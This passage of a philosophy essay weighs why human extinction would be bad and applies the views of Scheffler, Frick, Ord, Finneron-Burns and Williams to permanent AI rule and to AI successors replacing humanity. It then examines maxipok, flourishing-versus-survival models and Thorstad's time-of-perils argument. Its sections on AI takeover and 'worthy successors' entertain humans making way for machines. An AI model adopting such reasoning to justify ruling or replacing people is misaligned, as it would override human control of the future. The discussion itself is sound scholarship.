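A more serious difficulty is that humanity will end someday, whatever anyone does. The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the 2013 book, asked whether this would make life a Ponzi scheme, in which each generation relies on the next until nobody is left to join. Scheffler discusses a scene in the film *Annie Hall* in which a nine-year-old boy refuses to do his homework because the universe will eventually break apart. Scheffler says that people need humanity to last only for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after they die, and speculates that they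 don't know how to fit billions of years into their ordinary thinking.

This describes a limit of human imagination but does not justify treating a near end of humanity differently from a distant one. A better reply is that most projects need only a finite time to produce their benefits. A cure for cancer that saved people for a million years would have been well worth finding, even though eventually nobody would be left to save.

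### Frick on preserving humanity

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which Frick favours, is that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake. He has in mind a species that can reason, respond to moral considerations, and produce art and science. The right response to something valuable is often to preserve it, which need not involve making more of it. Someone who values blue whales will want the species to survive but need not want as many whales as possible.

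Suppose two futures each last a million years and everyone in them is equally happy, but one has a billion people at a time and the other has 100 billion. On the total view, the larger future is 100 times as good. On Frick's view, humanity's final value is a strong reason to prefer either future to extinction but no reason to prefer the larger one. He can therefore accept that creating an extra happy person is morally neutral and still hold that extinction would destroy something of great value.

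Frick also discusses a difficulty with neutrality that the philosopher John Broome calls "greediness". Suppose a policy harms people alive now but leads to the birth of additional happy people. If the harm is bad and the births are neutral, the policy should be bad overall. But if neutrality means that adding people makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good as before, the combined result may also be neither better nor worse. The supposedly neutral births would then have offset the harm. An appeal to humanity's final value explains why humanity should survive without giving extra people any weight, but it doesn't settle how a government should judge such a policy.

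A species may have no value beyond that of its members' lives and achievements. Even if it does, preserving that value may require very little. A disaster that permanently reduced humanity from eight billion people to 10,000 would leave the species in existence. Frick can condemn the deaths and say that such a small population might lose the arts and sciences that made humanity valuable. But if those 10,000 people kept a rich culture going, the absence of billions of people from each later generation would not make the outcome worse on his account.

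### Ord on the past, virtue and the cosmos

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives three reasons to protect humanity besides his argument about the value of the future. The first concerns the past and draws on Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Earlier generations built up knowledge and institutions and handed them on, and a generation that let humanity die would fail to do the same. It would also leave nobody to right the wrongs humans have done.

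Ord's second ground is a set of virtues that a whole civilisation can have or lack. He compares humanity to an adolescent whose powers have grown faster than her prudence and patience. His third ground is cosmic significance, because humans may be the only beings in the reachable universe who can understand it or act for moral reasons. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he writes that if humanity fails, an "upwards force" towards what is best or just will vanish from the world.

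One objection to the appeal to the past is that a duty to look after an inheritance is not a duty to produce heirs. Perhaps someone who inherits a house should keep it standing, but she needn't have children so that somebody can live in it. Ord could answer that many people made sacrifices for future generations and would have thought those sacrifices wasted if those generations never existed. But people alive today never agreed to carry out their ancestors' plans, and can reasonably reject some of them.

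The appeal to virtue explains why it would be wrong to go extinct through carelessness, but it doesn't obviously apply to a civilisation that considered the matter for centuries and calmly chose to end. Rarity alone does not make something valuable, because a unique disease would not be worth keeping. Cosmic significance can therefore only add to a value that humanity already has, and it would diminish if we discovered wise aliens nearby.

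### Finneron-Burns on whom extinction wrongs

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), uses contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The grounds for rejecting a principle must be personal, meaning they must concern the principle's effects on someone.

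Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. She rules out the first because people who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject anything, and the second because the loss of civilisation is not in itself a burden on any particular person. So killing everyone would be a terrible wrong, but extinction might wrong no one if people freely stopped having children and nobody suffered as a result.

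If Scheffler's conjecture is right, the psychological harm would be very large. Someone who secretly made everyone infertile would shorten no lives, but on his view the people affected could complain of losing confidence in much of what they cared about.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, broadly agree with what Finneron-Burns and Frick say in favour of survival, but they deny that this kind of contractualism prevents us from giving weight to people who might never exist. If they are right, Finneron-Burns needs a separate argument for excluding such people. Contractualism also covers only what people owe to one another. Scanlon allowed that there can be good reasons not to destroy a natural wonder, even if destroying it wrongs nobody. Someone could therefore accept Finneron-Burns's account of whom extinction wrongs and still agree with Frick that even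 a voluntary extinction would be a great loss.

### Williams on loyalty to the human species

Barnett called it speciesist to value the human species over and above its members. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended partiality to humans against the charge of speciesism in *The Human Prejudice*, published after his death in 2003. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, explains that Williams denied that treating humans differently from other creatures expresses a prejudice like racism or sexism.

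Williams thought that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. Christopher Grau quotes him as saying that there is "no other point of view except ours" from which human activities can have or lack significance. Someone who gives special weight to humans is therefore not making a false claim about their importance to the universe. Williams also thought that people openly accept "he's a human being" as a reason to help someone, whereas racists usually have to support their attitudes with false beliefs about the people they despise.

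Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who understand humans well and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. A person who believed in judging everything impartially might feel obliged to agree with them. Williams thought the right question to ask that person was which side they were on.

Grau reports that many philosophers think a commitment to humans as such needs a justification. Teaching notes titled *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raise a good objection to Williams's appeal to point of view. A human being can judge, from a human point of view, that humans are not more important, so critics of human privilege don't have to take the universe's point of view. Nationalists can also ask which side someone is on, but the answer doesn't settle whether their cause is just.

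Williams's argument is best taken to show that partiality to humans isn't automatically irrational, but it doesn't show how strong this partiality should be. Most people think parents may favour their own children but may not poison a rival's child. Someone loyal to humanity can likewise recognise that torturing an animal or a sentient AI would be wrong.

### Permanent AI rule over surviving humans

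Ord counts a permanent dystopia under AI as an existential catastrophe. The works by Scheffler, Frick, Finneron-Burns and Williams do not discuss permanent AI rule, so applying their arguments to it requires inference.

If humans went on having children under a mild AI ruler, most of what Scheffler feared in the infertile world would not happen. Musicians would have later audiences and parents would have grandchildren. But political activism and institutional reform, which he thought doomsday would undermine, would be just as futile if people could never again change anything important. Medical research would also lose its point if the AI did it far better. In his 2018 book, Scheffler also wants the generations to continue "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". Harsh AI rule would clearly fail that standard, though mild AI rule might partly meet it.

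Frick argues for humanity's survival, and humanity would survive under AI rule. But a conservationist would be disappointed if the last tigers lived only in cages, because she also values how tigers live. If humanity's value lies in reasoning, moral judgement and creative work, an AI that kept a few thousand sedated humans would preserve the species but very little of its value. An AI that left people free to write novels and argue about justice would preserve much more.

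Ord's additional grounds count more strongly against AI rule. People who fought for the vote or against slavery passed down a capacity for self-government that their descendants would lose under AI rule. Losing control through haste would clearly be imprudent. Humans could still recognise what was just, but they could do little to bring it about beyond their own small circle. Unless the AI cared about justice itself, Ord's "upwards force" would be almost gone.

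On a contractualist view, people living under the AI can object to a principle that lets it rule them forever without their agreement, because they exist to make the objection, and their children will be able to make it too. By Finneron-Burns's reasoning, a voluntary and painless extinction might wrong nobody, while permanent AI rule could wrong every generation that lived under it. That doesn't mean people should prefer extinction, since someone can have a serious complaint about how she is treated and still be very glad to be alive.

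Williams's argument would allow humans to resist even an excellent AI ruler without first proving that it governed worse by some neutral standard. But someone loyal to humans needn't want them to hold power, and could welcome AI rule if they thought people would be safer and happier under it.

### Replacement by successors who live well

In a footnote, Scheffler imagined that humans were about to disappear and that a new species of nonhuman persons would suddenly emerge on Earth. He thought this might offer some consolation, depending on what these successors were like and how their history was related to ours. But he doubted that it would seem as good as human survival, partly because he thought people want a "personalized relation to the future". They like to imagine the future as a social world in which they would still have a place, more like a party they had to leave early than a gathering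 of strangers.

Scheffler hopes later generations will share our most important values, but shared values alone would not satisfy him. He also thinks it matters that humans survive, even though their values will change in ways we can't foresee and might not welcome.

AI successors would be less alien to us than his new species, because people would have built them and trained them on human writing. They could take over some human projects completely. A mathematician might be content for a machine to finish her proof, and a historian might hope that machines would go on reading about Rome. Other projects, such as cancer research, would have no point for AI successors because they would not have cells.

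Traditions don't always require biological descent either. Monasteries have lasted for centuries by recruiting new monks, most of them unrelated to the old ones. An AI that understood a tradition and cared about it could perhaps join it in a similar way, though it is hard to see how a cooking tradition could survive among beings that don't eat. Scheffler's argument requires people who value what they inherit, so an AI that merely stored the recipes would not satisfy it.

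In his 2018 book, Scheffler describes a chain of generations whose members are "causally related in familiar ways". Crocker (2021) doubts that the familiarity matters, arguing that people would and should care about later generations for much the same reasons even if the causal links were very unfamiliar. If Crocker is right, being trained by humans might connect an AI successor to humanity about as well as being born to them would. Even then, Scheffler's wish for human survival would remain, because his footnote does not base it on causal links alone.

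Whether Frick's argument counts against replacement by AI depends on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns notes in a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, that Frick raises this question at the end of his article without giving a positive answer. She thinks most people, when pressed, treat humanity almost as a corporate entity, independent of the individuals who make it up, rather than as simply all living humans. A university, for example, can outlive all the professors it has employed. AI systems might be able to join humanity and carry it on if it is like that, but replacement would destroy humanity if it is a biological species.

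Mogensen groups Frick with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist even when they could exchange them for something somewhat better. On this view, a college should not give up its distinctive character just because a slightly better college could take its place. If the same is true of humanity, Barnett's point that an AI civilisation might contain as much wellbeing as a human one would not justify replacing humanity.

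Ord counts new moral agents created by humans as part of humanity, so his cosmic argument also applies easily to AI systems that respond to moral reasons. Such systems might honour the past as well as human heirs would.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, applies several positions on extinction to a superintelligence with the wrong values. On "equivalence views", which include Finneron-Burns's, extinction is bad or wrong only because of how it comes about. If AI systems killed everyone, their happiness afterwards would not excuse them. If people freely chose to have no more children and left the world to AI, the outcome might be neither bad nor wrong. On "further-loss views", such as those of Scheffler and Frick, something of value would also be lost, even if people chose extinction freely.

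Williams's aliens are the closest of these cases to a takeover by superior AI, though he wasn't writing about machines. Faggella's "worthy successor" might well have all the aliens' virtues, but Williams's argument implies that a human could admit this and still refuse to make way for it. Sutton's charge of aggression was about dictating the whole future, and refusing to let one's own kind die out is a much smaller demand.

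The table's middle column gives what each author wrote about nonhuman successors. The verdicts on mild AI rule and peaceful replacement are inferences. "Peaceful" means that humans die out by choice, without violence, and the successors live well.

| Author | Mild but permanent AI rule | What the author says about nonhuman successors | Peaceful replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheffler | A loss, mainly for projects that need human influence | Some consolation, but probably not as good as human survival | A grave loss |
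| Frick | A smaller loss than extinction if human culture thrives | Leaves open what counts as humanity's survival | A grave loss if humanity is a species |
| Ord's additional grounds | A grave loss | New moral agents created by humans count as humanity | Acceptable if the successors are moral agents |
| Finneron-Burns | A wrong to everyone ruled without consent | Her four reasons concern human beings | Perhaps no wrong |
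| Williams | Humans may resist it | Humans need not side with superior aliens | Humans may refuse it |

### What an impartial definition leaves out

Bostrom, quoted by Convergence Analysis, writes that there is no reason to suppose the biological species "tracks what we have reason to value". Scheffler and Williams each offer such a reason. Suppose that the last humans die childless and in comfort, and that happy, intelligent machines carry on. Under Greaves's extinction-based definition, this is not an existential catastrophe, because intelligent, sentient life from Earth continues. Scheffler would still expect people to see this as a grave loss, however well the machines lived.

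Greaves allows in a footnote that a sufficiently large loss of value other than wellbeing could in principle make an event an existential catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human future would contain wellbeing worth 50, that humanity's survival is worth another 30, and that extinction without successors is worth 0. If only wellbeing counted, replacing humanity with successors whose wellbeing is worth 60 would be a gain of 10. If humanity's survival counts as well, replacement is a loss of 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. That is a serious loss, but too small to be an existential catastrophe even if the threshold is 50 per cent. If humanity's survival were worth 100 instead of 30, the loss would be 60 per cent, which is above that threshold.

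This works for Frick, who thinks humanity has a value that anyone ought to recognise. It fits Scheffler and Williams badly, because the reasons they give are partly reasons for humans in particular. A woman whose son dies is not consoled to hear that a happier child was born elsewhere the same day. She need not think the world as a whole has become worse, and she has not miscalculated its value. Similarly, someone could agree that the universe would be no worse with machines in place of people, and still consider the end of humanity one of the worst things that could happen.

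The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the most important reasons to prolong the species are partial reasons, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reasons. AI successors could make that conflict arise sooner. If it became clear that machines would use the world's resources to create much better lives, people reasoning impartially might conclude that humans ought to make way, even though human attachments would give them strong reasons to stay. Even then, humans might not have to die out for the machines to flourish, since keeping humanity alive on Earth would take so few resources.

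## Whether reducing existential risk should come first

Bostrom's maxipok rule recommends that everyone who wants to help the long-run future work on preventing an existential catastrophe. Someone can reject this rule and still think such a catastrophe would be terrible. Some critics argue that people could do more good by improving the futures in which humanity survives. Others argue that if humanity faces high risks in every century, getting through this one is worth much less than it seems.

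### Bostrom's rule of thumb

"Maxipok" is short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom's case for it rests on his estimates of the number of future lives, which make safety far more important than speed. He concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that, for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later recommended maxipok to anyone acting out of impersonal concern, but described it as at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion".

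A rule of thumb is attractive here because nobody can calculate how a policy will affect the next billion years. It is often easier to judge whether the policy makes nuclear war or an AI takeover more likely.

But Bostrom's 2003 argument compared reducing existential risk only with speeding up technological progress. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agreed that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important but denied that this favors reducing existential risk in particular, since a much broader class of actions might affect that potential. For example, a better constitution for a future world federation could improve every century that followed without making extinction any less likely.

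### Two ways to raise expected value

*Beyond Existential Risk* develops this objection with a formula that compares an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money under their control:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- ΔEV is the amount by which the action raises the expected value of the future above the baseline.
- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if the person does *x*, and Pb is that probability under the baseline.
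- Kx is the expected value of the future if the person does *x* and no existential catastrophe happens, and Kb is the same for the baseline.

If a future after an existential catastrophe counts as 0, the action is worth PxKx and the baseline PbKb. The formula rearranges the difference between them into two terms. The first, the "existential impact", comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and the second, the "trajectory impact", comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

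MacAskill and Assadi use an invented case to show that the two can conflict. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If Kb is 1, then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95, so

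ΔEV = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Maxipok still recommends the world government, because a 5 per cent loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe and the rule gives no weight to smaller losses.

The result depends on the size of the risk. If a world government removed a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI, with the same loss of 0.05, the net gain would be 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. The example also assumes that the bioweapons pose a risk for only one century. If they posed a 1 per cent risk in each of the next ten centuries, humanity would have only about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten without the government, and would again do better to accept it. The example shows that following maxipok can be a mistake, but not that it often is.

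### Whether nearly all futures are very good or nearly worthless

MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the claim that possible futures fall into one cluster of little or no value and another of very high value, and that nothing people do can move the future outside the two clusters. If Dichotomy is true, futures at 40 or 95 per cent of their possible value hardly ever occur, and following maxipok would rarely be a mistake. If people can also affect which cluster the future lands in, and the differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between them, then trajectory impact is always small. Any action that does nearly the most good overall must then also do nearly the most to prevent catastrophe.

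One defence of Dichotomy is that any decent civilisation will eventually become nearly ideal. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach "the optimal track" over time. A civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 per cent.

In an economic version of this defence, people's satisfaction has the form U = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral goals. Extra personal spending adds less and less satisfaction, while extra moral spending keeps adding about the same amount. Someone with U = ln(*x*) + *y*/1,000,000 would spend his first million on himself and everything after that on moral goals, so if he had a trillion, 99.9999 per cent of it would go to moral goals. In a rich enough future, nearly all resources would go to moral goals even if people's moral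 motives were weak.

Some selfish desires don't fade in this way. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems for the sake of having them. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive will stop wanting more once he is, but two people with that ambition may never stop competing. People could also spend their fortunes on mistaken moral goals. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggested that people who want to do whatever is right will tend to agree as they share evidence, but accepted that someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows won't come to agree this way.

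The next defence is that value has an upper limit. A bounded total utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function that levels off, such as the hyperbolic tangent. With that function, a total of 3 units has a value of 0.995, and multiplying the total by a hundred raises the value by only about half a per cent. Nearly every civilisation that survived and did reasonably well would therefore be close to the best possible.

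A limit on value supports maxipok only if it is low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but not so low that the world is near it already, in which case a long future would add little. A bounded view also makes today's choices depend on how many happy people lived in ancient societies or live on distant planets, which is hard to believe. If there are a great many, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value rises almost in proportion to what humanity adds. Someone with a bounded view should then act much like someone who thinks value has no limit.

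A limit on how good the future can be doesn't imply a limit on how bad it can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a future in which the whole solar system supports beings in excruciating pain. Someone can gamble on a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before this begins or make the population of sufferers ten times as large. If ten times as many sufferers are ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, the values of bad futures don't all cluster near zero, and making a terrible future somewhat less terrible could do enormous good.

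A further defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than the others that any civilisation not devoted to it achieves almost nothing by comparison. This defence needs neither moral agreement nor a limit. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best use "valorium". To make the claim precise, they ask whether it produces more than a thousand times as much value as the average of the other good uses that are likely.

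They point out that valorium must be far better than the likely uses of matter, not just almost every *possible* arrangement of it. Almost every possible arrangement of metal fails to be a car, but that is no reason to expect a car company to fail. The evidence on whether valorium is that much better is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second, though twice is far less than a thousand times. Sensations such as brightness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that strong experiences are less extreme than their causes.

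Most people also seem to prefer ten guaranteed years as good as the best moments of their lives to a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9 per cent chance of ten neutral years. This suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than those moments, though they may be unable to imagine it. Evolution might explain why people know so little about extreme joy. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so intense pain was more useful than intense joy. Other kinds of minds might have joys as intense as our worst pains. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

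They think Dichotomy would be doubtful even if valorium existed, because different groups might divide up space. Distance could make star systems easy to defend, so the first division might last. If groups devoted to valorium controlled 30 per cent of the resources, the future would have about 30 per cent of the value of the best one, even if everyone else produced nothing of value. Raising their share to 31 per cent would be a large gain without changing the risk of catastrophe.

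The commenter who gave the example of chickens and cows replied that dividing resources might support Dichotomy. Suppose a thousand groups each have an independent 30 per cent chance of using their share well. The proportion of all resources used well will nearly always be close to 30 per cent, so futures will again form two clusters, one near zero and one near 30 per cent. But this makes the average hard to influence only if the groups develop independently. An AI system that advised all the groups, or a treaty that bound them all, could move the higher cluster.

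Uncertainty weakens Dichotomy too. Someone who gives some credence to each of several theories, only some of which imply Dichotomy, should expect a fair chance of intermediate futures. A defender could answer that much more is at stake if valorium exists, so that possibility should dominate the calculation. But by the same reasoning, a valorium a hundred times better still should dominate the first unless it is at least a hundred times less likely, and so on without end. Always following the most extreme theory looks like a poor way to make decisions.

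Maxipok could also be defended without Dichotomy, by doubting that anything short of extinction permanently changes history. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and that brief events can lead to it. For example, a dictator might hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and have AGI by the end.

### Maxipok as a heuristic

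In another comment on the forum post, a reader objected that maxipok is a heuristic, so cases where it fails cannot refute it. The reader argued that it should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might realistically follow. On this view, MacAskill and Assadi refute only the claim that nearly all impartial altruists should adopt maxipok as their guiding principle ("strong maxipok"), and the reader rejects that claim too.

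The same commenter defended a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most harmful lock-ins would reduce the future's value by over 90 per cent and so be existential catastrophes themselves. Anyone following maxipok would then already be trying to prevent them, and would not need a new rule to address AI-enforced dictatorship. That would answer much of the objection. But the commenter offered the figure as an intuition and allowed for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that does good and one that doesn't. The world government is another exception, since it would reduce the future's value by 5 per cent.

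MacAskill and Assadi propose that altruists work on "grand challenges", in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Their examples include rules for dividing up space and the rights of digital beings. The commenter complained that they never show that this would do more good, in expectation, than following maxipok. That is a fair criticism of the recommendation, though not of the world government example.

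Maxipok may also be easier for rivals to agree on. Another commenter thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision procedures to make permanent. But people who agree on a goal may still disagree about how to reach it. A reader of the newsletter version of *Against Maxipok* pointed out that one person might try to reduce the risk from AI by slowing its development, while another might press ahead to solve alignment before someone careless builds a dangerous system.

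### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell present a simpler model in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, published in 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They approximate the expected value of the future as *S* × *F*. *S*, or surviving, is the probability of getting through this century without a near-total loss of value. *F*, or flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive in this sense, as a share of the best future that people could feasibly achieve.

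In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests illustrative figures of 80 per cent for *S* and 10 per cent for *F*, which he says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10 to only 12.5 per cent would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

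| Surviving | Flourishing | Lost by failing to survive | Lost by failing to flourish | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

These ratios compare complete solutions to both problems, and nobody knows how to bring about the best feasible future. The ratio is lower for smaller improvements. With *S* at 80 per cent and *F* at 10 per cent, an extra percentage point of survival adds 0.001 and an extra percentage point of flourishing adds 0.008, which is 8 times as much.

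"Surviving" in this model means that nothing has happened by 2100 to make it all but certain that the future will be within a tenth of a percentage point of zero value, whether or not people are still alive. If an AI with worthless goals took over and kept humans much as humans keep pandas, that would count as a failure to survive. But a takeover that killed everyone and led to a civilisation worth 2 per cent of the best feasible future would count as surviving with very little flourishing. Someone who expects unaligned AI systems to create that much value would therefore have to classify most work against AI takeover as work on flourishing. MacAskill and Trammell say that they don't want to win the argument by reclassifying such work, so the figures are best read with work against takeover counted as work on survival.

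They also argue that saving the world may be worth less than the model implies, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. If someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that the world was the badly run one, so the expected value of *F* is 1.9 per cent instead of 10 per cent. The reasoning is sound, but the size of the effect depends on the invented numbers. A well-run world might also face a high risk from AI if the technology proved unusually hard to control.

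MacAskill and Trammell expect flourishing to receive less attention than survival because people have strong selfish reasons to avoid dying. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, cutting a tenth of a percentage point from the chance that everyone in the country dies would be worth more than $1 trillion to Americans, while hardly anybody would pay to improve the use of distant galaxies.

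MacAskill favors working on flourishing, but he says the strongest argument against his view is that people may be unable to do much about it. For this reason, he isn't confident that flourishing deserves higher priority than survival. People don't know what the best future would look like, and the institutions that will decide it may not exist yet. AI safety took many years to become an established field, so a new field could still be getting started when superintelligence arrives. MacAskill and Trammell think the work is more worthwhile if AGI is at least three years away.

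They answer that AI safety once seemed just as speculative, but researchers made progress by working on current systems. Researchers could do the same for flourishing by studying which values to give today's AI models, how AI affects public reasoning, or who should own minerals from asteroids. These are reasonable places to start, but early rules on asteroid mining may have little effect on who controls other star systems.

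MacAskill and Trammell guess that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times as large as that of survival, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. If the last two factors cancel, extra effort on flourishing should do about 100 times as much good. They still recommend substantial work on both, and say people should often choose between them based on their own skills. This is sensible given how little anyone knows about tractability, but it means their advice depends much more on that factor than on the ratio of 36.

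### Why high risk can make survival less valuable

Bostrom's calculations assume that humanity will probably reach an enormous future if it avoids the dangers of the near term. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines what happens if the dangers never end. He starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

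*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If humanity gets through the present century, it gains *v* for that century and then faces the same prospects again, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Adding these gives *v*/*r*. Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, but leaves later risks alone. It raises the chance of getting through the century by *fr*, so its value is

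*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving this century's risk is worth half as much as one century of human life, whatever the value of *r*. If *r* is 20 per cent, halving it adds 10 percentage points to humanity's chance of surviving the century, but the future that this might save is worth only five centuries. If *r* is 2 per cent, halving it adds one percentage point and might save a future worth fifty centuries. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth just one century of human life, which is a great deal but far less than Bostrom's 10⁵² lives.

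Measuring the reduction in percentage points further weakens the case for reducing a high risk. Taking one percentage point off a 20 per cent risk is worth a twentieth of a century, while taking it off a 2 per cent risk is worth half a century. So people who think humanity faces great danger every century have less reason than optimists to expect an enormous benefit from reducing the danger now.

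Thorstad tests whether the result holds under different assumptions. If people could cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, and not only in this one, doing so would still be worth only five-ninths of a century when *r* is 20 per cent. If instead the value of a century grows with the square of elapsed time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when *r* is 20 per cent, but nearly 50,000 when it is 0.2 per cent.

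Value could also rise far more abruptly. If computers around the sun were running Bostrom's 10²⁵ emulations a thousand years from now, and those minds lived well, a single century then would be worth about a million billion of ours. Even with a 20 per cent risk in every century, humanity would have an 11 per cent chance of surviving that long, so survival now would again have astronomical value. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, warns against assuming rapid and lasting expansion, since demographers expect the human population to shrink. That forecast is a good reason for caution about the number of future humans, but it is much weaker evidence about digital minds.

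The model also treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. If permanent AI rule left people with fairly good lives, preventing it would do less good than the formula implies. If the AI created a hell that lasted far longer than human civilisation would have, preventing it could do vastly more good.

### Why the reply needs risk to fall

The usual reply to Thorstad is that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". On that view, new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will become very low if people get through it. Surviving this century would then give humanity a real chance of lasting for millions of years.

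The risk has to fall soon and sharply. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance on every day of a year. The first should do a lot to stay safe, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does today, and might do better to enjoy the time she has left.

The table shows the value, measured in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20 per cent a century during the dangerous period.

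| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Even 160 centuries is not an astronomically long time. For humanity to have a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, the later risk would have to average less than about one in 14 million per century.

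Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how wisdom would reduce risk by a factor of thousands. For instance, if all countries acted as one, they might care about the whole world's safety instead of only their own. Thorstad estimates that this would make large countries value safety at most about twenty times as much, because India and China each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population.

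Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that rich societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In his economic model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety, and under some conditions the best policy drives risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments that risk will fall, but objects that the main dangers come from technology such as AI and synthetic biology rather than from consumption. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. Countries also have reasons to leave safety spending to others.

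Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only about one in ten thousand per century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A superintelligence that controlled Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars without much difficulty.

Advanced AI may offer a better reason to expect the risk to fall. *High risk, low reward* mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority capable of managing existential risks, an idea it credits to Bostrom. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside because it raises too many questions about AI to settle in one paper. Yet it fits the views of many people who think the present risk is high. They expect much of that risk to come from losing control of AI, and humanity may have to survive the arrival of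 superintelligence only once. If that went well, AI systems could watch for engineered diseases, enforce agreements and keep institutions stable for an extremely long time.

If the danger lasts one century and the later risk is one in ten million per century, cutting the present risk from 20 to 18 per cent is worth about 200,000 centuries. Someone who gives this scenario only a 1 per cent chance, and otherwise expects a 20 per cent risk forever, should still value the reduction at about 2,000 centuries. People who want to give existential risk very high priority therefore need to show only a reasonable chance that the risk will fall very far, not that it will probably fall.

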